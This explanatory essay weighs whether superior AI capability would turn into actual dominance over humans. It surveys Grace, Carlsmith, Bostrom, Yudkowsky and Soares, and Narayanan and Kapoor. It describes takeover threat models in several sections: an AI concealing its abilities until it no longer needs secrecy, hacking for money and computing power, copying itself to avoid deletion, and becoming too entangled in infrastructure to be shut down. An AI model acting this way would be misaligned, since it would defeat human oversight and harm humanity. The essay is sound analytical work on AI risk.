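# Whether a more capable system wins in practice: being able to dominate and being likely to dominate

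## The gap between being able to win and being likely to win

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. The worry predates the technology. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing still more intelligent machines, and that this cycle could leave people far behind. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea from there. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised it in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning of extinction by 2001. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president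 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Arguments in this tradition usually conclude that people will lose because the machine will plan, invent and persuade better than they can. This skips many steps between greater ability and victory. People and their institutions already hold the money, the factories, the weapons and the authority to make law. A system might be able to defeat them in some circumstances that never arise. It might also end up in charge without defeating anyone, if people hand over what it needs.

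Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, writes that "intelligence is not the same as power". One of the three questions is whether a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The more general question is how likely it is that slower and less capable people, who start with nearly everything, would lose out in practice to faster and more capable systems.

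### The last step of the basic argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, condensed the case for alarm into three steps before looking for holes in each ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems pursue will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights".
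3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

"Superhuman" here means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower bar than superintelligence. We might expect goal-directed systems because they are economically useful and because training may produce them without anyone intending it. We might also expect their goals to be bad, because acceptable goals are hard to specify and nobody has a reliable way to instill any particular goal.

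The step from bad goals to a bad future shifts from what AI systems could do to what is likely to happen, and the shift is easy to miss. The headline claim is that the future will very likely be bad, but Grace explains it as the claim that a set of ill-motivated systems, of a scale likely to occur, would be *capable* of taking control from humans. Two scenarios are meant to support this. In one, superhuman AI destroys humanity rapidly, either through extraordinary skill at technology and scheming or through a burst of self-improvement. In the other, it gradually accumulates power and resources because its greater intelligence makes them easier to get than they are for the average human. Grace's objections, including the social sources of human success and the limited room for improvement at some tasks, are mostly reasons to doubt that a moderately superhuman system could do either.

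Other writers have treated this step as a separate premise. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) some of that power-seeking scales up until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

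Carlsmith gave the scaling-up premise 40%. That figure is conditional on everything before it, so it describes a world in which AI systems have already done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas, and it still comes out below even odds. The reason is that the success of a bid for power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's own abilities, and the opposition will probably have better defences than people had in 2021, some of them built with AI. All six estimates multiply to about 5%. Had Carlsmith treated successful disempowerment as certain once the damage began, the product would have been about 13%. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.)

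In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) above 90% within our lifetimes, and listed the many things that would have to go right to avoid it. A commenter, titotal, complained that the inevitable success of a rogue AI was "not even stated as a premise". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that human ability in science and engineering is an evolutionary accident with obvious flaws, that engineers should be able to do far better on purpose, and that enough computing hardware probably exists already. These are serious points, but they address only how capable the system would be and leave out what it would be up against.

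### Capability, power and decisive advantage

Some of the confusion comes from the word "intelligence". If it means the ability to achieve one's goals, the claim that the more intelligent party wins is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Carlsmith avoids this by using the word only for being better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly excluding "achieving objectives".

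Two terms help to keep this separation clear. A *capability advantage* is being better than a rival at the mental work that matters in a contest, such as planning, invention and persuasion. *Power* is being able to bring about outcomes in the world, which also depends on resources, access, allies and legal standing. The *incumbents* are the people and institutions that hold resources and authority when a more capable system appears. These terms are imprecise. Grace considers "control" and "power" vague, and doubts the basic argument's apparent assumption that control is zero-sum. If control is not zero-sum, a system could gain a good deal of it without anybody losing the same amount.

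A definition can also settle a question that should stay open. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define "extremely powerful" as having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. The definition is a good one, but it means that much of the difficulty lies in establishing the first premise. A reader can accept that AI will become far more intelligent than people without accepting that it will become extremely powerful in this sense.

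The standard term for a winning lead is Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, since a dominant power has to stay unassailable afterwards. A system that destroyed itself along with civilisation would have caused the catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

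Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale prefers to include plausible willingness in the definition, arguing that an option nobody would take hardly counts as an advantage. Under this definition, a bioweapon that kills 99% of humans might be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democratic government, which would never consider using it. Bostrom's distinction is more useful for judging how likely a system is to win, because ability and willingness require different evidence.

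### What "it would beat us" can mean

Someone who writes that a superintelligence would beat humanity may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that *some* advantage would be large enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, and the comparison does show that courage and numbers cannot close some gaps. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, but it leaves open how big the gap between AI and humanity will be.

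A more demanding claim is that the actual advantage will be large enough to dominate, given what the incumbents have by then. Carlsmith points out that there is a wide range between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", and that a system can far outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best technology. The size of the advantage also depends on how quickly a project pulls ahead. One that does so in hours or weeks may develop weapons that its rivals are decades from having. Pimpale argues that present methods point to slower progress, over months or years, with several projects advancing at once, which makes a decisive advantage less likely for any of them.

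The final claim is that a system with a large enough advantage will try to use it and will succeed. "Try" describes behaviour. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the argument does not assume AI systems will be conscious or have humanlike desires. The system's goals matter here, and so does its *granted access*, which is what others let it do or use, such as accounts, money, machines and legal rights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence for policymakers, treats capability, propensity and an enabling deployment environment as separate factors behind a loss of control. It divides the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can act through, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot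 lacks, however capable the chatbot is.

The familiar comparison with animals makes it easy to confuse being able to dominate with being likely to. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. At most, this is evidence that a difference in intelligence *can* lead to domination. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

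### Does control follow control, or intelligence?

The claim that AI systems would win out over time needs some account of how control moves from one party to another. Grace uses two imaginary rivals, Charlotte and David, to separate two hypotheses about this. The first is that whoever has more overall control now will tend to have an even greater share later, so if Charlotte starts ahead, her lead will tend to grow. The second is that whoever has more intelligence now will have a greater share of control later, even if the rival has more of everything else. If Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she could start poor and friendless and still end up with more control than he has.

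The hypothesis that control leads to more control is easily confused with the hypothesis that intelligence leads to more control, because both describe an advantage that grows. Applied to humans and AI, however, they favor opposite sides. Humans start with nearly all the control, so if control leads to more control, time favors them. The danger comes from the effect of intelligence, which has to be strong enough to outweigh any advantage humans gain from already having control. Grace knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh differences in starting resources.

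Both hypotheses are bad news for people if AI systems first acquire a large share of control by some other means, most obviously because people give it to them. The tendency of control to grow would then favor the AI systems. The handover would be the crucial event, and superior intelligence would matter mainly as people's reason for making it.

The intelligence hypothesis also has a weak and a strong reading. "A greater share" may mean only that Charlotte's portion grows. A system whose share of the world's wealth grew fiftyfold, from a thousandth to a twentieth, would still be a minor power. The conclusion that humans lose control requires the strong reading, in which the more intelligent party overtakes the other. It also requires this to happen before the incumbents notice and change the rules.

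### Sudden takeover and gradual displacement

Humans could lose control in two different ways. In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems quickly seize control against resistance. In *gradual displacement*, humans lose control bit by bit as decisions and resources pass to AI systems, without open conflict.

The older literature mostly describes the sudden kind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms that look far from existential build up until they cross a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further, arguing that ordinary incentives could cause people to lose their influence over the main systems of society without a single transformative advance in AI or an overtly hostile machine. Official documents now recognise both kinds. *The 2026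 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it in loss of control.

The division of authors into camps is only approximate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, groups Carlsmith with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as sources of accounts in which AI rapidly seizes control. But Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume rapid escalation or a single dominant system, and allows for many AI systems of comparable strength competing and cooperating while humans are left out.

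A sudden takeover succeeds only if the AI's advantage is large enough to beat the incumbents while they resist. But a system could gradually displace people it could not have beaten, if they never resisted. Bales and colleagues give three ways in which AI systems might acquire power: extreme capability, sheer numbers (software is easy to copy), and humans voluntarily giving it up, as when a military hands control of its drones to AI. Only the first requires the AI to be far more intelligent than people. Arguments that slower and less capable humans will be unable to avoid handing over power need separate treatment, because showing that humans would win a fight does not answer them.

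### Everything must go right, or only one thing

Even people who agree about each ingredient can disagree wildly about the total. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a takeover by one particular route needs five things to go the system's way. It has to escape notice, get hold of computing power, raise money, find people or machines to act for it, and withstand the response when humans catch on. Give each condition an 80% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

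0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a route to dominance depends on five independent conditions, each 80% likely to hold, it has about a 33% chance of working. If there are three such routes, also independent of one another, the chance that all three fail is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A sceptic who pictures one route and a pessimist who pictures three can therefore accept the same 80% for every condition and still disagree about whether dominance is more likely than not.

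Both views have defenders. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger calls the idea that AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering "disjunctive", because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* applies this reasoning to whole scenarios, with alternative ways for an AI to become dangerous, gain autonomy and turn on people. Soares multiplies the probabilities for human survival instead, because he thinks survival requires everything to go right. For Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds: technical limits on AI, a ban, harmless goals, or reliable oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of holding,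 and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance.

Independence is doubtful in all of these sums. The conditions for a takeover share causes, and the obvious one is the quality of the defence. Poor monitoring makes it easier to escape notice, and probably also to steal money and computing power. Routes share the same weakness, since a government that cannot stop one attack may not be able to stop another. To see the effect, suppose there are even odds that defences turn out weak, in which case each condition holds with 95% probability, or strong, in which case each holds with 65%. The average is still 80%. (Within each kind of world, the conditions and routes remain independent.)

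| Invented case | Each condition | One route with five conditions | At least one of three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| Weak defences | 95% | 77% | 99% |
| Strong defences | 65% | 12% | 31% |
| Even odds of weak or strong | 80% | 44% | 65% |

The shared cause raises the figure for a single route from 33% to 44% and lowers that for three routes from 70% to 65%. So a sceptic who multiplies conditions as if they were independent will tend to understate the danger, while a pessimist who treats the routes as independent will tend to overstate it. Both errors are small compared with the difference between the weak and strong rows, so learning which row better describes our world would change the estimate far more than finding a fourth route or a sixth condition.

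Most writers who multiply these probabilities know the problem. Soares concedes that the things humanity must get right are correlated through its general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the plain product, but argues that this competence is low. Carlsmith warns that people may underestimate how correlated the premises are, that adding premises tends to lower the answer, and that the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. both use conditional probabilities, asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, which makes the multiplication valid. But each number is then a judgement about an unfamiliar world. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is a guess about how people would cope after AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

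## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Carlsmith's estimate of 40% and Soares's near-certainty differ partly because they disagree about how much a capability advantage helps once people resist. Sceptics point out that many brilliant people have no money, machines or authority. The usual reply is that no human has ever been as intelligent as the systems in question would be, and that differences between species are a better guide than differences between people.

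### The argument from human dominance

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the familiar comparison between humans and chimpanzees "pretty compelling" before questioning it. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans and have better teeth, but humans overtook them by working out how to make spears and, much later, rifles. A machine as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond chimpanzees would presumably come up with inventions of its own, and our rifles might then matter little.

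Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of their book. Their example of a cavalry regiment in 1825 concerns imagination as well as firepower. An officer who tried to picture a stronger enemy would have thought of more horses and heavier cannon, because radar and nuclear weapons depend on physics that nobody knew. The officer's failure to see how the regiment could lose was no evidence that it would win, and our failure to see how a program inside a computer could defeat an army likewise proves little.

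They also hold that we can predict who will win without predicting the moves. We know a beginner will lose to a chess champion, but we would have to play as well as the champion to predict each of the champion's moves. They call such a prediction an "easy call" and apply the term to people losing control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The chapter's online supplement, *We’d Lose*, covers why it would be "a dicey affair" to counter, contain or keep up with such systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, reports that people in this camp think nobody can predict precisely what would happen after a superintelligence escaped human control.

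A prediction can be sound even when we don't know how the outcome will come about. We trust that a chess champion will beat a beginner because champions and beginners have played each other many thousands of times under the same rules. There is no such record of contests between people and superintelligence, so the forecast that superintelligence would win has to rest on the size of the gap in ability and on the assumption that the contest is mostly one of skill.

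The cavalry comparison assumes that the modern army has tanks, fuel and trained crews as well as knowledge. Suppose instead that a few hundred modern engineers arrived in 1825 with their knowledge but no equipment. The cavalry regiment would easily defeat them at first, but after twenty undisturbed years with access to some foundries, the engineers might well be invincible. A new AI system is in a similar position. It has knowledge and can think, but it has to get everything else from the world, and people may or may not leave it alone while it does.

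Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, described on the podcast Clearer Thinking how greater intelligence could lead to dominance through technology. He said a system as smart relative to us as we are relative to ants could develop technologies that we would struggle to imagine, and that this would "in principle, probably" give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. That gap in intelligence is far larger than the one in the basic argument, which needs systems only somewhat more capable than the best human.

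### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the most detailed account of how intelligence might lead to control. He lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system that excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What it could bring the system |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improvements to its own thinking |
| Strategizing | Plans that reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
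| Social manipulation | Human helpers, and release from confinement |
| Hacking | Stolen computing power and money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Wealth to spend on influence, services and hardware |

A system that excelled only at amplifying intelligence could use that skill to acquire the other five on Bostrom's list. Bostrom's takeover scenario follows this route. At first the system depends on its programmers. It then becomes better than they are at improving its own design, and its abilities increase rapidly. It hides these abilities and its preparations until it is strong enough to no longer need secrecy, then acts openly. Bostrom concluded that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage.

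The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power follows partly from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). If those domains include strategy and persuasion, a superintelligence is by definition better than anyone at recruiting help and overcoming opposition. It is unclear whether real systems will be equally good across domains, or will excel at technology research long before they can manipulate a suspicious official.

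Uneven ability is only partly reassuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can create serious risks without being broadly superior, if it combines specialised abilities with wide deployment and influence over important decisions. But its advantage also depends on its opponents, and skill at hacking is much less useful when the defenders have it too.

### A genius in the stone age

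Grace thinks the argument from human dominance misidentifies what made humans dominant. Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from overseas. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than from his own. People shared and accumulated small discoveries. They also got better at working together. Alice might see several tribes meet occasionally, whereas Bob has banks and instant messaging.

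Without this inheritance, Grace writes, human-level intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Intelligence doesn't seem to bring overwhelming advantages within a single society either, since geniuses live much as average people do. So a system twice as smart as any human would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

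Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, did not make the work quick. Being somewhat smarter than one person would therefore not be enough for an entity to produce better weapons alone, because it would have to match the work of about a hundred thousand people.

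Most of the people in that headcount built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and far fewer worked on the physics. A superhuman physicist might replace a large part of the scientific staff and still have no bomb, because enriching uranium requires industrial plants. The project is strong evidence that resources matter, but weaker evidence that one mind could not match the thinking of many, and Grace allows for exceptions to the second claim. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, society as a whole cannot solve a ten either. The first system that can would surpass all of humanity at such problems while being only slightly better than the best individual.

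One reply is that an AI system is very different from Alice. It learns from the written record, so it starts with much of Bob's inheritance, and its owners can run many copies. Grace largely accepts this, guessing that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. That may make them more competitive than a simple comparison of individual intelligence would suggest. Some knowledge is harder to get by reading, such as what people pick up from habits and customs or what builders put into a factory's machinery without writing it down. But an AI that people let into factories and offices could probably learn much of that too.

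After this concession, the accumulated-knowledge argument no longer gives a reason to expect that AI systems will stay weak, but it implies that their power would depend on two things. The first is how much thinking they do in total, and how much of it serves their own ends. Grace thinks that systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, while systems equivalent to a million human civilisations probably can. The second is their position in society. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or obey them, and AI systems may have none of these advantages. If companies own the systems and sell their work, the proceeds go to the owners.

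Humans will also have AI tools of their own, which will make them harder to beat. Grace expects an agent to keep its largest advantage in brief, rapid tasks, where having to pick up a tool hinders a human most. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally does better at the grocery store than someone who has to get out a calculator, but hardly does better when buying a house. On this view, people with good tools could compete in slow, important work such as advanced science, but would struggle in strategic situations that change quickly, which might include an attempt to seize control.

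Grace also tests the whole argument by substituting corporations for AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, exceed any individual's abilities, seek power and have interests that diverge from everyone else's, yet we do not generally consider them an existential threat. Perhaps this is because they consist of people, who can restrain them, or because they are not smart enough. In that case, anyone making the argument about AI needs to state those differences and show that they matter.

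### Limits outside the system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in separating capability from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them as complaining that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor instead use capability and power, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, says the dispute centers on a diagram of how rising capability might lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence treat greater capability as bringing greater power more or less automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation come between the two.

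Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the harm the delay does. A highly intelligent AI could perhaps design a replacement in a day, but putting it into use would still require coordination and institutional reform. For similar reasons, they think that people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals, and that keeping control does not look especially hard.

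*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a notation that helps to locate the disagreement:

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

In this expression, c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for authority that others have delegated, k for coordination and coupling, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. The function F has no specified form, so the expression is only a list of what might matter. If F multiplied capability by delegated authority, a system with no authority would have no power, however capable it became. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is close to this. If capability instead increased the other inputs over time, because a persuasive system wins authority and a productive one earns money, then c alone could eventually determine how much power the system has. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom expect something like this.

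The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, the cycle that Good described, within two to ten years of writing. The resulting models would be so capable that any calculation about what AI cannot do would be moot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement leaves the external bottlenecks unchanged, though they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs. Neither reply settles much, because the forecasters assume that enough capability can get around any institutional limit, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume that it cannot get around these limits.

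A more specific criticism concerns which systems the essay covers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour, with people in control and AI doing much of the work, does not by their own account apply to superintelligence, which they find incoherent as usually conceived. But superintelligence is exactly what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accepts that people might monitor and check AI systems for a time, but predicted in a debate with Kapoor that this period would be brief, ending when AI became better at the monitoring too.

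It is also doubtful that people could enforce external limits on a much more capable system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers several ways humans might still intervene after a superintelligence exists, such as denying it access to weapons of mass destruction or shutting it down, and finds none of them convincing. The system could gain access by hacking, or could become so entangled with power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would disrupt society. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts such a system with the Roman dictator, an official who received exceptional powers but whose advantage over other Romans was limited and depended on their society. Society might be unable to enforce limits on a radically more capable agent.

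These objections are strong when a system is already deep inside critical infrastructure. They are less useful for explaining how it got there, which usually starts with people choosing to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external "and should be", and call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their claim that capability will not turn into power therefore depends partly on people taking their advice.

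### Patel on who holds power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) first considered defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, a definition Carlsmith avoids. By that definition, the most intelligent people alive would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would have surpassed everyone. Hardly anyone who talks about superintelligence means this. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists do not run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power may be less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

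Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about how much power intelligence brings, because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, gives its president authority. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on specific valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with acquiring such authority. Patel does not deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

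Readers of the essay raised good objections. Even if extreme power does not go to the most intelligent, it may still require a lot of intelligence, along with charisma and a taste for risk. A president with an IQ of 70 is hard to imagine. A comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, questions the point about training because companies will want AI that can run a multinational corporation, which requires strategic planning, getting people to do things, cybersecurity and managing large organisations. These skills overlap much more than chess does with the skills needed to take control.

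Among individuals, the link between IQ and income is modest, but among countries, average IQ and prosperity go closely together. Some of the national correlation probably runs the other way, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children. Patel explains the difference by spillovers, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can build things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

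This is close to Grace's account of Alice and Bob and leads to a similar conclusion. If power belongs to well-coordinated groups, the question is whether AI systems will form better groups than people do. One reader argued that a single AI is already effectively a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer its memories, and that AI systems face far fewer barriers in communicating with each other than with people. If automated firms outcompeted all others, they could gradually displace people without a mastermind. It would matter a great deal who owned the firms and whether the owners still made the decisions.

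Grace thinks AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because people do not understand them well enough to know what they value. A firm may prefer a less capable worker that it can trust. However, Grace can imagine AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote, but speak so persuasively that people are always at risk of voluntarily handing them power.

### How much room is there above us?

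A capability advantage can only be as large as the task allows. Tasks vary enormously in *headroom*, which is how much better than the best humans anyone could be at them. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no amount of intelligence would let a player beat a good human within the rules. Grace gives the fork as another example. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, even a superhuman designer could improve them only slightly.

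Some tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too complex rather than too simple. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow into large errors in the forecast. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecast, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about twenty, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Most of that gain comes from better instruments. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements soon runs out of things to improve, and Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than humans can.

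In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the essay's ideas, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking helps most with computational limits, but it cannot supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, and the guide he wrote with Kapoor accordingly predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

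Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had taken us to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant the ability of people using tools, not biological ability. People forecast with polls, statistics and now AI, they argue, so their performance rises as the tools improve, and well-equipped teams can forecast almost as accurately as the data allow. They may be right about elections, but their argument does not apply to tasks where thinking time is the main constraint, such as searching software for flaws.

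*The Power of Intelligence* asks how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities if it had arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory and were bound only by the laws of physics. Lesser systems could not do anything that this one couldn't. The essay questions the common assumption that such a system's power would be practically unbounded, but grants that it would be a bit suspicious if humans were already close to the limit. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement over humans in the domains that matter, though this "isn't obvious".

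Success in competitive tasks depends on being better than the opponent. There is nearly always room to improve, but rivals improve too and may cancel the gain. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, leaving everything as it was before. Narayanan and Kapoor already see something similar in legal services and scientific research, where productivity gains lead to an arms race and produce little of value to society.

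A struggle for control looks most like a competitive task. To win, a system would need a reliable edge over the opponents it actually faced, who might have powerful AI of their own, but it would not have to be vastly better than humans in absolute terms. Grace says that competitive gains cancel out only "as long as your opponent keeps competing and taking back what you just won". In a struggle for control, unlike in a courtroom, the winner may be able to stop the loser from competing again, so an edge that would cancel out over many rounds could be decisive in one.

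Greater intelligence can help more in some parts of such a struggle than in others. Predicting how governments, companies and crowds will react to a long chain of moves is probably like forecasting the weather, so an elaborate secret plan may fail because events are too unpredictable, though a system that can improvise quickly depends less on long plans. Intelligence can help more with breaking into computers. It can also help with inventing a weapon, but somebody still has to run the experiments and make the parts. Unlike chess players, neither side has to follow fixed rules. The stronger side may have moves that the weaker side does not know exist, as the cavalry comparison illustrates, and incumbents can rewrite laws, disconnect machines or refuse to deal with a system.

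### What each side would have to show

The arguments of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom require that a system with a large capability advantage be able to turn it into resources and authority before the incumbents notice and stop it. Human dominance over chimpanzees does not establish this, because our ancestors took many thousands of years to gain it and the chimpanzees had no idea what was happening. The cavalry comparison does not establish it either, because it starts after one side has already turned its advantage into power. Bostrom's superpowers are ways a system might do this, but he does not estimate how often hacking or persuasion would succeed against people who were looking out for it.

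Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people continuing to withhold access and authority from systems that could make better use of them, even when a competitor has stopped withholding. They have good reasons for thinking that capability does not automatically confer power, but they have not shown that people will keep withholding power from capable systems. Patel's forecast about automated firms suggests that many owners would have a strong incentive to grant it. Grace's reassurance depends on AI systems doing only a small part of the world's thinking, or spending little of their thinking on gaining power, for long enough that people learn to handle them.

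## Starting resources, allies and the choice of when to act

Greater intelligence may help a system gain power but not enough to overcome a large head start. Grace points out that money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination also help, and an AI system may begin with none of them. Among people, intelligence makes up for the lack of such things slowly, if at all. Grace gives a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Someone who inherits a few million dollars starts with more than those extra earnings would add up to over a lifetime.

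### What each side holds at the start

The incumbents begin with nearly everything that a contest would require.

| Asset | Who has it at the start | How an AI system could come to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Companies and governments | Its owner already runs it on them |
| Electricity | Utilities and their customers | Its owner pays the bill |
| Armed force | States | A military could give it control of drones |
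| Money | People, firms and governments | A firm could let it manage accounts |
| Legal standing | People and corporations | Legislators could grant it rights |
| Numbers | About 5 billion people of working age | Its owner can run many copies |
| Trust | People and firms with a record | It could do good work for years |

Nearly every entry in the last column depends on a decision by people. The main exception is theft, but a system that stole money or computing power would have to keep it while the owners looked for it.

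The law also favours the incumbents. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that an AI system is property, so its owner may copy, restrict, modify or delete it at will, and the state enforces the owner's rights. If a system injured a chief executive or copied itself elsewhere to avoid deletion, government agencies would almost certainly take the company's side without needing to be persuaded. The law coordinates millions of strangers by giving them the same default response, and AI systems would need some other way to coordinate like this.

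Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that legal ownership would hold. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans will end up with nearly all the real power.

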